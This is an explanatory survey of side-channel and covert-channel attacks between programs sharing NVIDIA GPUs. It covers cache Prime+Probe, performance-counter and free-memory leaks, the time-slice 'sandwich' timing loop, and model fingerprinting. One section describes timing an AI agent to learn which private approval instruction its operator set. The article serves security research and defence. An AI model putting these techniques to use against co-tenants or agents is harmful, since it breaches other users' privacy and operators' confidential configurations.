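# Side channels and covert channels between workloads that share GPUs

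## What do programs on one GPU share, and how can sharing leak information?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that runs thousands of small threads at the same time. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, and they now do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. Data-centre GPUs are expensive, and one program often cannot keep a whole chip busy. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, point out that this is especially true of inference (running a trained model to get answers) when requests come in small batches. Operators therefore put different users' programs, called co-located workloads, on the same GPU or in the same server.

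The system normally prevents workloads on the same GPU from reading each other's memory, but they can still slow each other down when they need the same resource. This slowdown, called contention, carries information about the program that caused it.

In a side channel, an observer infers a victim's secret from a by-product of its computing, such as timing. The victim is doing its ordinary work, so the attacker can use only the signals that work happens to produce. In a covert channel, two cooperating programs communicate through a hidden path although the system forbids it. The sender already holds the secret and deliberately creates contention that an accomplice can measure. It might be malicious code inside a job that has no network access, for example. Researchers often build the covert channel first because they control the sender, which lets them measure how quickly and accurately a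 shared component can carry information.

### The parts of a GPU

Most of these experiments use NVIDIA GPUs, so NVIDIA's terms are the usual ones. A program on the computer's main processor (the CPU) launches kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU. The GPU spreads each kernel over its streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the basic compute blocks. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, uses an H100, a data-centre GPU with 132 SMs.

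Each SM has its own first-level (L1) cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. All the SMs share a larger L2 cache, which is 50 MB on that H100. Data in neither cache has to come from the GPU's main memory, which is 80 GB. Reads are fastest from L1, slower from L2 and slowest from main memory, so a program can tell where its data was by timing its own reads. Many of the attacks use these timing differences.

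Programs use virtual addresses, which the hardware must translate into physical ones. A translation lookaside buffer (TLB) caches recent translations. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a small TLB at each SM, backed by a memory-management unit for the GPU. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) covers attacks through another TLB level that programs on one GPU share.

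Programs also share parts at the edge of the GPU chip or outside it. Copy engines move data between GPU memory and the computer's main memory over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards, or in some systems over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster link, which also joins GPUs to one another. A hardware scheduler on the GPU picks whose work runs next. The driver, software on the host computer, handles memory requests and kernel launches. On a server that separates users by containers, one driver serves them all. *Memory Under Siege* (2025), another survey, lists memory buses, PCIe and on-chip networks among the paths that leak through contention. Even when each user has a separate GPU, some parts remain shared. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a leak in the host's memory system.

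### Four ways to share one chip

By default, programs on an NVIDIA GPU take turns using the whole chip, which is called time slicing. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* (2025) warns that this mode offers no memory isolation. The warning sounds worse than it is, because each program still runs in its own context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, and each context has a distinct address space, according to NVIDIA's *Concepts*. The practical problem, according to Kubernetes' *time slicing* documentation, is that all containers draw on one pool of GPU memory, so a container that takes too much leaves the others short.

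The Multi-Process Service (MPS) runs kernels from several processes at once. An administrator can cap the share of threads each process can use, but according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, the cap does not reserve resources for that process, and kernels from different processes may run on the same SM. NVIDIA designed MPS for cooperating processes. Its server accepts only one user's programs by default, and the mode that accepts several users does not isolate them from each other. An experiment that runs attacker and victim together under MPS therefore assumes either that both use the same user account or that the operator has chosen the multi-user mode.

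NVIDIA's vGPU software lets several virtual machines share a GPU. According to NVIDIA's *Overview*, in time-sliced mode each virtual machine has a fixed block of GPU memory for as long as its virtual GPU exists, but the SMs run work from only one virtual machine at a time. The table compares these modes with Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits the chip. In the MIG row, the divided parts are from NVIDIA's *MIG User Guide*, and the shared parts are from Gu and colleagues and Nazaraliyev and colleagues.

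| Mode | Who runs when | What it divides | What it leaves shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time slicing | One program at a time | Time | SMs, caches and copy engines (in turns), memory capacity, driver |
| MPS | Several programs at once | Address spaces; optionally, a cap on threads | SMs, caches, memory bandwidth and capacity, scheduling hardware |
| vGPU, time-sliced | One virtual machine at a time | Time and a fixed block of GPU memory | SMs and copy engines, in turns |
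| MIG | Several programs at once | SMs, L2 cache, memory controllers and GPU memory | PCIe link to the CPU; the driver, where tenants use containers |

What can leak depends on the sharing mode. Under MPS, two programs can compete for the same circuit at the same time, so one can detect the other's demand as it happens. Programs that take turns never run on an SM at the same time, so one can learn about the other only from effects that outlast the switch (such as displaced cache entries), from the length of the turns, or from components they share without taking turns (such as the driver).

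### From slowdown to signal

In an invented example, an observer repeatedly reads the same block of data from the L2 cache and times each round. When the observer is alone on the GPU, a round takes 100 microseconds, give or take one. When a neighbour runs a kernel that pulls large matrices through the same cache, the observer's reads have to queue and the round takes longer. The observer logs eight rounds of 100, 101, 112, 113, 112, 100, 111 and 100 microseconds. The observer can tell from these times that the neighbour worked for about a third of a millisecond, paused, and then worked again for about a tenth, without accessing the neighbour's memory. The pattern is easy to see because the delay of about 12 microseconds is much larger than the usual jitter of one. If the jitter were 15, the observer would have to average over many repetitions to detect the delay.

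In *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, Kim, Lim and colleagues timed an empty loop on an RTX 3080, a desktop GPU, under time slicing. The loop took 2.5 milliseconds alone and about 3.2 milliseconds when it shared the GPU with a program whose kernels lasted 0.5 milliseconds. The GPU had paused the loop for 0.5 milliseconds to run the other program, and the remaining 0.2 milliseconds were overhead. The loop used no data, so competition for cache space could not have slowed it.

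Contention can be much worse when programs run side by side. Han and Talbot (2026) found in *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* that, under MPS on an A100, the generation before the H100, a single group of 32 threads could slow another program's matrix multiplication on the same SM by up to 750 times. This attack disrupts the other program rather than spying on it, but it suggests how little MPS does to separate two programs inside an SM.

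Timing one's own work in this way shows that a neighbour is busy. Prime+Probe, a technique that came to GPUs from attacks on CPUs, also shows which part of a cache the neighbour used. It relies on the way caches store data. The hardware assigns every memory address to one of many small groups of slots, called sets, and a set in the H100's L2 cache has room for 16 entries. When a set is full, a new entry has to push out an old one. The attack goes as follows:

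1. The observer finds enough of its own addresses to fill one set. NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to sets, so this step can take a good deal of reverse engineering.
2. It reads those addresses, which fills the set with its own entries (the "prime").
3. It waits while the victim runs. If the victim reads an address that belongs to the same set, the cache pushes out one of the observer's entries.
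4. It reads its addresses again and times them (the "probe"). Fast reads mean that the entries are still there. A slow read means that one had to come from GPU memory, so somebody else has used the set.

Repeating the procedure over many sets gives a rough map of where and when the victim was active in the cache, but doesn't reveal the victim's data. A covert channel needs only one set. In the standard version, as Han and Talbot describe it, the sender evicts the receiver's entries to send a 1 and does nothing to send a 0. The same method works on a shared TLB, which holds address translations instead of data.

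### What a neural network gives away

A neural network is a chain of layers, and software usually runs each layer as one or more kernels. Gu and colleagues counted about 19,000 kernel launches in a single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model.

How long a kernel runs and how much memory it reads depend on the size of its layer. A layer that connects every input to every output has a million weights (the numbers that training adjusts) if it has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and 16 million if it has 4,000 of each. At two bytes per weight, the smaller layer occupies 2 MB and the larger one 32 MB, which is more than half the capacity of the H100's L2 cache. The larger layer needs 16 times as many multiplications for each set of inputs, and it pushes many more of an observer's entries out of the shared cache.

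Real traces broadly follow this logic, with exceptions. When Kim and colleagues recorded image classifiers during training, VGG-13 produced a longer repeating pattern than VGG-11, which has two fewer layers. Doubling the number of filters in each convolutional layer of ResNet-50 (a filter detects one kind of visual feature) also lengthened its pattern. But versions of ShuffleNet V2 with different numbers of filters produced patterns of similar length and differed only in the measured times. Kim and colleagues attributed this to optimisations in that design that save memory and computation.

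The values of the weights are much better hidden, because a GPU takes the same time to multiply by 0.3 as by 0.7, and the weights in an ordinary network layer don't affect which addresses the program reads. Common GPU implementations of the AES cipher, by contrast, look up table entries at positions that depend on the secret key. Han and Talbot recovered a complete 128-bit key by timing the encryption kernel.

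Three attack goals are easily confused. Model fingerprinting identifies which model from a known list a victim is running. Architecture extraction recovers a network's layers and their sizes, but not its weights, and doesn't need a list that contains the victim's model. Weight recovery would give the attacker the trained numbers themselves and, together with the architecture, a working copy of the model. These terms are not always used consistently in papers. For example, Kim and colleagues use "model recovery" for a classifier that picks one of 20 known models, which is fingerprinting.

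A fingerprint can still be valuable, because an attacker who learns that the victim runs a published model can download its architecture and weights. Gu and colleagues add that the attacker can guess what the victim uses the model for and craft inputs that exploit its weaknesses. A fingerprint helps little against a company's private model, which will not be on the attacker's list of known models.

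Language models also leak information about each request, because inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores intermediate results. In decode, it produces the answer one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, with one pass per token. Kernels tend to run longer in prefill, so they launch less often than in decode. An observer who can detect this change in launch rate can time each stage. A longer decode stage means a longer answer, and on many models a longer prefill stage means a longer prompt.

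### The usual attack and its score

Most of these studies make the same assumptions about what the attacker can do (the threat model). The attacker runs an ordinary program, without administrator rights, on the same hardware as the victim and has no access to the victim's data. The experiments mostly assume that the attacker has already found a way onto that hardware. Gu and colleagues also assume that the attacker can read a clock on the GPU, which any program may do. To prepare their attack, Nazaraliyev and colleagues used a modified driver to work out how the target hardware behaves, but the attack itself needed no special rights.

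The attack usually has two phases. In the offline phase, the attacker runs each candidate model on similar hardware, records timing traces, and trains a classifier to tell the models apart. Gu and colleagues collected 300 traces for each of 20 language models and varied the prompts so that the classifier would not just learn patterns specific to one request. In the online phase, the attacker records a trace alongside the real victim and feeds it to the classifier. Kim and colleagues use "offline" differently, for a last step in which the attacker classifies traces it has already recorded.

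Many studies report the result as an F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of the classifier's answers for a given model that are right. Recall is the share of that model's actual runs that the classifier catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a victim runs model A 60 times, and the classifier labels 50 traces "A", 45 of them correctly. Precision is 90 percent, recall is 75 percent, and F1, their harmonic mean, is about 82 percent. F1 is low when either precision or recall is low. If the classifier labeled only one trace "A", and did so correctly, its precision would be 100 percent and its recall under 2 percent. The ordinary average of the two would be about 51 percent, but F1 would be about 3 percent.

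When there are many candidates, researchers often compute F1 for each one and average the results with equal weight. Gu and colleagues report this average, called macro-averaged F1. Random guessing would score about 5 percent among 20 equally common models and about half a percent among 200 websites, so the same score is more impressive when there are more candidates.

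## What do performance counters and memory queries reveal about a neighbour's model?

The GPU and its driver collect measurements that a spy can use. Performance counters are hardware registers that count events such as cache requests, and programmers use them to find out why their code is slow. Any program can also ask the driver how much GPU memory is free. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, used these two sources to spy on a web browser and a neural network. They believed these were the first general side-channel attacks between two programs on one GPU. Earlier researchers had built covert channels on GPUs or recovered encryption keys by timing kernels that the attacker could trigger.

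### Three sources of leakage

In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on a GPU, because thousands of threads share fairly small caches and a spy can hardly tell whose access pushed out a given entry. Others have since made the technique work, but the 2018 team looked for coarser signals instead and found three.

One leak comes from the amount of free GPU memory. When a browser puts an image into GPU memory, this figure drops by the space the image takes up. The spy could query it about every 60 microseconds, often enough to log the time and size of each allocation. The leak doesn't depend on contention, since the spy reads the figure directly.

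Performance counters leak information less directly, because a program can read only the counts for its own kernels. A neighbour still affects those counts. If the victim pushes the spy's data out of a cache, the spy's next reads of that data miss, and its count of cache misses goes up.

The spy can also time its own operations. Naghibijouybari and colleagues confirmed that timing leaks information, but all the full attacks they reported used memory queries or counters.

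### How the spy interleaves its work

The spy can detect contention in its counters only if its kernels run alongside the victim's or in between them. To find out which was possible, the researchers ran pairs of long programs and recorded when each thread ran and on which SM. Programs written for OpenGL, a standard graphics interface, had no direct way to report this, so the researchers encoded it in the colours of the pixels the programs drew.

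Two graphics programs could run at the same time, and a small spy program could share an SM with a program drawing the full screen. Two programs written in CUDA, NVIDIA's language for general computing, could also run together under MPS. A CUDA program and a graphics program had to take turns. When the researchers launched a very long CUDA kernel, the drawing froze until it finished.

The CUDA spy therefore ran a long series of very short kernels between the browser's drawing operations. In each kernel, different groups of threads read from different sets of the texture cache, which holds image data. The browser used the same cache, so its activity changed the counts that the spy collected from each kernel.

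To attack the neural network, the spy ran under MPS and kept at least one block of threads on every SM. Some of its threads used the arithmetic units while others used the caches or main memory, so that it could detect contention for any of them.

### Websites and passwords

The researchers found the leaks on three NVIDIA GPUs of different generations (a Tesla K40, a GeForce GTX 745 and a Titan V), but their reported results all come from the GTX 745, a desktop card. For the website attacks, they loaded the front pages of 200 popular sites ten times each in Chrome. They reduced each memory trace to 37 features, such as the number of allocations and their average size. For the version that used performance counters, they kept the 22 most informative features, mostly from counters for main memory and the L2 cache.

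They then compared three standard classifiers. The table gives the best one for each task. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees, and the nearest-neighbour classifier used here chooses a label based on the three most similar training examples.

| What the spy inferred | Signal | Best classifier | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 200 websites | Free memory | Random forest | 90.4% | 89.9% |
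| Which of 200 websites | Performance counters | Random forest | 93.0% | 92.7% |
| What the user did on two sites (such as signing in or opening an account) | Free memory | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Size of a neural network's input layer | Performance counters | Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 86.6% |

The results in the first row depend on a browser setting. Chrome at the time normally used the CPU to turn a page into pixels, but the researchers switched this work to the GPU. With the default setting, the precision of the memory attack fell to 59 percent. The counter attack still reached about 91 percent, because the GPU had to fetch the finished images from memory either way.

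Window size also affects accuracy, though it's hard to say how much. In the 2018 tests, a classifier trained on full-screen windows was right 82 percent of the time on slightly smaller windows and 63 percent on windows of 800 by 600 pixels. In the journal extension, *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs*, Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2019) repeated the test with 100 sites and six smaller window sizes, and precision dropped below 10 percent. They solved this by inferring the window size from the memory trace, then using a classifier trained for that size. F1 was then between 92 and 95 percent at every size, but the attacker needs separate training traces for each size.

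The keystroke attack also monitored free memory. Each time the user typed a character into Facebook's password box, the browser sent a new picture of the whole box to the GPU, which took up 1,024 KB. The browser also redrew the box about every 600 milliseconds when nobody was typing, presumably for the blinking cursor, so a shorter gap meant a keystroke. If the spy saw a redraw 600 milliseconds after a keystroke and another 200 milliseconds later, the second redraw was a new keystroke, 800 milliseconds after the first.

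In a test with 250 key presses, the researchers subtracted a constant delay of about 10 milliseconds, after which over 70 percent of the measured intervals were within 4 milliseconds of the true values. From these timings, the spy learns the length of the password and the rhythm of the typing. Earlier work had shown that typing rhythm carries information about which keys a person pressed, but Naghibijouybari and colleagues did not reconstruct any passwords.

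Web pages could be victims of these attacks but could not launch them, because WebGL, the graphics interface for web pages, did not give access to any of the three signals.

### The size of one layer

The neural-network attack is the most relevant to model theft, but the spy recovered only the number of neurons in the input layer. It didn't recover the number of layers, their types, the sizes of the other layers or any weights. The paper's abstract suggests a much broader result by referring to the network's "internal parameters".

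The victim was a small training program from Rodinia, a collection of GPU benchmarks. The researchers varied its input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and recorded ten runs at each size, with counter readings from 100 spy kernels per run. If each size was double the one before, there were 11 sizes, and random guessing would be right about 9 percent of the time. The classifier's F1 score of 86.6 percent is clearly better than that, so the counters carry information about the size of the victim's input layer. But the classifier was tested on the same program and the same layer sizes it was trained on.

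The 2019 extension describes this attack as a proof of concept, though the researchers expected the same principles to work for arbitrary models. They also found that the victim's parameters still affected the spy's counters under time slicing, because each switch between programs imposed a performance penalty on the next kernel, which appeared mostly in its cache and memory counts. They gave no accuracy figure for this case.

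### NVIDIA closes the counters to ordinary users

The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA, which acknowledged the problem in November 2018. The flaw is listed as CVE-2018-6260 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. NVIDIA rated its severity at 2.2 out of 10, or low, on the assumption that the attack is complex and needs some action by the victim. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in a Spanish government database, lists a score of 5.5, or medium.

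NVIDIA released new drivers in February 2019, but according to its *Security Bulletin* (2019), administrators had to take further steps to deal with this flaw. Access to the counters is now restricted by default. On Linux, only the root account and other users with system-administration rights can use them (NVIDIA, *Known Issues*). On Windows, only administrators can (NVIDIA, *Manage Performance Counters Reference*). An ordinary user on a shared machine therefore can't run the 2018 counter attacks unless somebody has changed the settings.

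People do open the counters to non-admin users, because developers need them to tune their programs. *How To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non Admin Users*, a guide from the cloud provider Crusoe Cloud, uses an H100 as its example. The older Linux setting can't open the counters to one developer without opening them to every user of the machine. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA driver 610.43.02 arrives for Linux with Vulkan upgrades* (2026) covered the newer R610 drivers in May. According to NVIDIA, these drivers let an administrator give access to a single user or group and limit it to the user's own GPU context. If the old setting still allows access for everyone, it overrides the new permissions.

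Users in containers and virtual machines also need permission to read the counters. For a container, an administrator must either open the counters on the host or start the container with extra rights. With vGPU, the operator must enable profiling for each virtual machine that needs it, according to NVIDIA's *Special Configurations*.

The restriction also does not cover some signals. It applies only to NVIDIA's hardware, and in 2019 Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that other programs could affect counters on Intel's integrated GPUs in the same way. Researchers have also studied leaks through counts of NVLink traffic and of page migration, which moves blocks of memory between processors.

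The vulnerability entry covers only performance counters, and the memory query is a separate function. Naghibijouybari and colleagues tested defences against a classifier that used the query to identify which of 50 websites was open. Limiting programs to two queries per second still left the classifier with about 40 percent precision. Rounding the reported memory to steps of 8 MB cut precision to about 7 percent, and combining 4 MB steps with a rate limit cut it to close to 4 percent, compared with 2 percent for guessing. The query also works as a covert channel. A sender that allocated memory to signal each 1 could transmit about 4,000 bits per second.

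### What someone with full access can learn

Administrators can still read everything, and sometimes the administrator is the attacker, for example when a company sells its model as a sealed program that customers run on their own machines. *EZClone* (O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu, 2023) studied this case. The attacker has the victim's program file and runs it with administrator rights under nvprof, an NVIDIA profiling tool. Nothing else was using the GPU in the experiments. The attacker is thus the machine's owner reading a report on the victim's kernels, rather than a neighbour measuring contention.

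That report names each kernel and gives its number of calls and its total, average, shortest and longest running times. For example, when GoogLeNet, an image classifier, processed ten inputs, one convolution kernel ran 370 times and took 44 percent of the GPU time. EZClone uses only these per-kernel figures and ignores the order in which the kernels ran, so hiding or shuffling that order would not stop it.

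O'Brien Weiss and colleagues profiled all 36 image-classification architectures then in PyTorch, 50 times each, on a Quadro RTX 8000. A random forest trained on three quarters of the profiles correctly identified the architecture in all the rest. Three features were enough, all of them running times of particular kernels. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when the victim models were trained on a different image set with 10 categories instead of 1,000.

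This is model fingerprinting, although the paper calls it architecture extraction. If a company had added a few layers of its own to ResNet-50, the classifier would still output one of the 36 names. Telling 36 architectures apart is also easier than it sounds, because profiles of the same architecture on the same GPU hardly vary. For most of the classifiers, a single training profile per architecture worked as well as 38.

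The result also depends on the GPU. When the training profiles came from the RTX 8000 and the victim ran on a Tesla T4, or the other way round, the random forest identified fewer than half of the architectures correctly. The best classifier reached 72 percent in one direction and 75 percent in the other. It picked the right family, such as ResNet, 97 percent of the time, which could still help an attacker craft misleading inputs.

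A cloud operator is another possible attacker, and may see much less than a full profile. In *Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators*, Banerjee, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied what an attacker could learn from memory bandwidth alone, with the data and even the addresses encrypted. They tested a neural network accelerator on a programmable chip, not a GPU. Such an accelerator can't hold all of a model's weights at once, so it loads them in pieces. The size and number of the pieces depend on the layer, so each layer has its own pattern of memory traffic.

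The attacker in the experiment was a malicious hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines. It read a counter of transferred bytes 250,000 times per second while six image classifiers ran. The researchers first looked for the boundaries between layers and found 73.9 percent of them. On the simpler networks every boundary they reported was real, but on ResNet-50 only a third were. In a separate test, they gave the attack's layer classifier the correct boundaries, and it identified 95.3 percent of the layers. An attacker who had to find the boundaries first would do worse, especially on deep networks. The attack still comes closer to architecture extraction than EZClone does, because it works layer by layer and doesn't need the whole network to be on a predefined list, but the attacker must have profiled the possible kinds of layer beforehand.

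Banerjee and colleagues argue that an ordinary tenant could get similar information without performance counters, by constantly using the shared memory connection and watching its own bandwidth drop whenever the victim loads weights. They did not test this.

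## What does taking turns on a GPU reveal?

An ordinary program can no longer read the performance counters on most shared machines, but it can still measure how long it waits for the GPU. Under time slicing, it waits for the other program's turn to end, and how long that takes depends on how much work the other program has.

### How the GPU switches between programs

A program's kernels first enter a queue. According to Kim and colleagues, the driver collects each program's queued work into a "time-slice group" and keeps a list of these groups. The hardware scheduler cycles through the list and activates one group at a time. The active program keeps the whole chip for its turn even if much of the chip is idle, as *Characterizing Concurrency Mechanisms for NVIDIA GPUs under Deep Learning Workloads* (2021) points out.

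If a turn ends in the middle of a kernel, the GPU has to perform a context switch. *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling* (2025) describes how the GPU interrupts its compute units, saves the running kernel's state to GPU memory, and restores the state of the next program's kernel so that it can resume.

*GCAPS* (2024) estimated how long switching takes on two Jetson boards, small NVIDIA computers for robots and similar devices, by running several copies of a kernel at once. If switching took no time, four copies would take four times as long as one. The extra time averaged more than 200 microseconds per switch.

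Turns also vary in length. In *Berth* (2026), one program kept a data-centre GPU busy while another launched a tiny kernel at random moments. The tiny kernel never took longer than 2.26 milliseconds to finish, which was one full slice plus the switch. When the first program instead ran kernels of about 1 millisecond with idle gaps between them, the median wait was 0.69 milliseconds and the longest was 1.2, because the scheduler switched as soon as the first program ran out of work.

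Switching early keeps the GPU from idling, but it also creates the leak. If every turn lasted exactly 2 milliseconds, a waiting program could detect only that another program was using the GPU. Because turns end early, the length of the wait also reveals how long the other program's work took. Neural networks cause many turns to end early. In *Berth*, the image classifier ResNet-50 took 5.3 milliseconds to process a batch of eight inputs but kept the GPU busy for only 68 percent of that time. Another program could run in the gaps between its kernels.

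### Leaky DNN

An early attack on neural networks under time slicing still relied on performance counters. In *Leaky DNN*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a spy in one virtual machine while a neural network trained in another on the same GPU. Kim and colleagues recount that NVIDIA had already restricted the counters, so Wei and Zhang's team installed an older driver without the fix. The attack therefore needs a system that still accepts such a driver.

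The spy measured the penalty that each context switch imposes on the next kernel, an effect Naghibijouybari and colleagues had already noticed in the counters. The size of the penalty depended on what the victim had done since the spy's last turn, so a series of readings indirectly recorded the victim's operations.

But the profiling tool took readings so slowly that a layer of the victim's network could finish between two of them. According to *Time Will Tell* (2024), Wei and colleagues dealt with this by turning MPS off, which forced the GPU to alternate between spy and victim, and by launching extra spy kernels, which made the victim wait longer between turns and spread each of its layers over more readings. They also attacked training instead of inference, because training takes longer and repeats the same sequence of layers.

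Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2026), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, describe how the attack turned the readings into an architecture:

1. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a type of neural network suited to sequences, labelled the operations in the trace, such as convolution or pooling.
2. Separate LSTMs estimated the settings of each layer, including the number of neurons or filters, the filter size and the stride (how far a filter moves at each step).
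3. The attack corrected unlikely sequences with common design rules, such as the rule that convolution layers usually come before pooling layers.

The victims were a simple multilayer network and two image classifiers, ZFNet and VGG16. Mohammadi and colleagues report that the attack reconstructed the two classifiers "with high precision". This architecture extraction went much further than the 2018 counter attack, which recovered the size of a single layer. But the correction step assumes a conventional design, which ZFNet and VGG16 both have. It would help less with an unusual network and could introduce errors.

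### Timing without counters

A spy doesn't need counters to identify which of several known programs its neighbour is running. *Side Channel Attacks in Computation Offloading Systems with GPU Virtualization* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2019) tested this on an Intel integrated GPU shared by two virtual machines. The spy repeatedly ran a small kernel that read a number from a random place in memory, squared it and wrote it back. For each victim workload, the researchers collected 1,000 sequences of 1,000 timings.

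A random forest distinguished an idle desktop, a 4K video and a computer game with an F1 score of 0.95. It also identified which of five known image classifiers was running, without error. There were only five candidates, and some were easy to tell apart because they used the GPU much more heavily than others.

Liu and colleagues attributed the slowdown to contention for memory and arithmetic units. But Intel's system gave the whole GPU to one virtual machine at a time, so some of the delay may have come from waiting for a turn. The kernel Liu and colleagues used relied on both memory and arithmetic, which makes the two explanations hard to separate.

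### The timing loop in TIMESLICE-SANDWICH

Kim and colleagues isolated the waiting time with their empty loop, which runs in a single thread and hardly competes with the victim for anything.

The spy needs a clock that keeps running while the loop is paused. The GPU's own cycle counter is unsuitable on some models because it stops during other programs' turns. Kim and colleagues used CUDA's event timers, which are available to any program and have a resolution of half a microsecond.

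They first had to find the longest possible turn, which NVIDIA does not fully document. They ran loops of between 0.5 and 10 milliseconds on an RTX 3080, first alone and then next to a program that repeatedly multiplied matrices for 1.8 milliseconds. Loops of up to 2 milliseconds took the same time in both cases, because they started and finished within one turn. From 2.5 milliseconds, the loop took about 2 milliseconds longer next to the other program, enough time for one matrix multiplication and 0.2 milliseconds of overhead. The delay increased again at 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5 milliseconds, each time because the loop needed one more turn to finish. Finer measurements put the first interruption at 2.1 milliseconds, so a turn lasts about 2 milliseconds at most. The limit was the same next to a graphics program, and also on the other two GPUs they tested.

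The spy then chooses a loop that is slightly too long for one turn. On the RTX 3080, Kim and colleagues used a 2.5-millisecond loop. The GPU ran it for about 2.1 milliseconds, switched to the victim, and then ran the remaining 0.4 milliseconds. The attack is named for the way the two parts of the loop sandwich the victim's turn.

Suppose a spy's loop takes 3 milliseconds alone and 4.8 milliseconds when a neighbour shares the GPU. The loop is too long for one turn but fits into two, so the GPU interrupts it once. The neighbour held the GPU for 4.8 − 3 = 1.8 milliseconds. If 0.2 milliseconds of that was overhead, as on the RTX 3080, the neighbour's own work took about 1.6 milliseconds. The spy runs the loop twice more and measures 3.7 milliseconds, then 3.0. The neighbour held the GPU for 0.7 milliseconds in the second round and had no work waiting in the third. Thousands of these measurements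 in a row make up a trace of the neighbour's activity.

The subtraction gives the length of one turn, which may be only part of a kernel. If the victim's kernel needs 3 milliseconds, the GPU splits it into turns of about 2.1 and 0.9 milliseconds, and the loop may measure either one. In tests with victim kernels of different lengths, the measurements for kernels of up to 2 milliseconds fell into clearly separate groups, but those for longer kernels were noisier. Longer loops did not help, because they measured several turns together.

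### Models and websites

In the neural-network attack, the victim trained one of 20 image classifiers in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The spy recorded one trace for each pass through 4,000 images. Kim and colleagues trained an LSTM on traces from all 20 models, then tested it on 100 new passes per model, 50 with the same images and 50 with images the attacker had never used.

In the website attack, the victim opened one of 200 popular sites in Chrome while the spy took 6,000 measurements. On Google's page, the blinking text cursor produced a regular pulse in these measurements. Microsoft's page produced two bursts when it loaded new images, and a video on TikTok's page kept the GPU busy throughout.

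| GPU (release year) | F1, 20 models, same images | F1, 20 models, new images | Accuracy, 200 websites, time slicing | Accuracy, 200 websites, MPS on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti (2018) | 94.9% | 94.0% | 92.1% | 91.9% |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | 93.7% | 93.5% | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 95.8% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 95.2% |

The average F1 score for the models was 94.40 percent, compared with about 5 percent for guessing. New images hardly lowered the score, so the classifier was mostly responding to the model rather than the particular images. However, both sets of images came from ImageNet, and a very different kind of training data might have a larger effect.

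The correct website was among the classifier's top three guesses about 97 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues recorded all the traces for each site within about four days and tested the classifier on a fifth of them at a time. Its accuracy would probably drop as sites changed their designs.

Other programs on the GPU make the attack much less reliable. On the RTX 4090, Kim and colleagues repeated the model attack with one, two or three copies of a benchmark program in the background. The average F1 score was 85.87 percent when the number of copies was the same during training and attack, and 67.67 percent when it differed. The lowest score, 50.16 percent, came from a classifier trained with one copy and used with three. That is still about ten times better than guessing, but the spy would name the wrong model about half the time. An attacker could narrow this gap by checking how many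 programs are running and choosing a classifier trained for that load. NVIDIA's standard monitoring tool shows this number to ordinary users.

The website attack works even with MPS on because Chrome draws pages through graphics interfaces, and CUDA programs still have to take turns with graphics programs, as they did in the 2018 tests. When Kim and colleagues ran the loop next to a CUDA matrix multiplication under MPS, the two programs no longer took turns. A spy under MPS therefore can't use this method against a neural network that also runs under MPS, although it can still look for ordinary contention.

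### Detecting a setting inside one model

*PolicySniff* (Fu, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of loop to detect a much smaller difference. The victim was an AI agent, a language model that can take actions such as deleting files. Its operator had given it one of two private instructions: to ask for approval before consequential actions, or to go ahead without asking. The spy knew the wording of both instructions and tried to find out which one was active.

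Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. An instruction can affect timing because it influences which experts the model selects, even when the rest of the request is identical. The software in this experiment ran each selected expert as a separate piece of work, so a different selection could take a different amount of time. In the first experiment, requests ran about 83 milliseconds faster on average with the instruction to ask.

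In a larger test on one A100, the spy identified the instruction with 94.17 percent balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on the two settings. Guessing would score 50 percent. Fu and colleagues fixed their method before collecting the data and committed to their predictions before looking at the answers, so they could not have tuned the classifier to the test.

The measurement is convincing, but the test conditions made the attack easier. The spy program had recordings of both settings from the same GPU running exactly the same tasks, it had the order of the requests, and no third program was running. The attack would also be easy to notice, because it raised the victim's median running time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. With longer pauses between loops, the median was 3.8 seconds, but accuracy dropped to 62.5 percent.

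### Hiding the length of a turn

Restricting performance counters or partitioning the caches does little to stop the timing loop, which depends on neither. An operator could block CUDA's event timers or make them less precise, but Kim and colleagues expect that attackers could find another clock.

Kim and colleagues also propose two changes to the schedule, which they did not test. The system could change the limit on turn length during an attack. The spy's loop would then stop working properly, because it has to match the longest possible turn. NVIDIA's DRIVE OS, an operating system for vehicles, already supports three limits. The system could also give every program turns of equal length, whether or not it has enough work to fill them. The spy would then always measure the same delay, but this would waste GPU time whenever a program finished early, as ResNet-50 did in *Berth*.

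A system could also try to detect the spy. Existing detectors look for unusual numbers of cache misses and similar events, but the spy's empty loop causes very few. A new detector could look for a program that keeps launching identical, nearly idle kernels.

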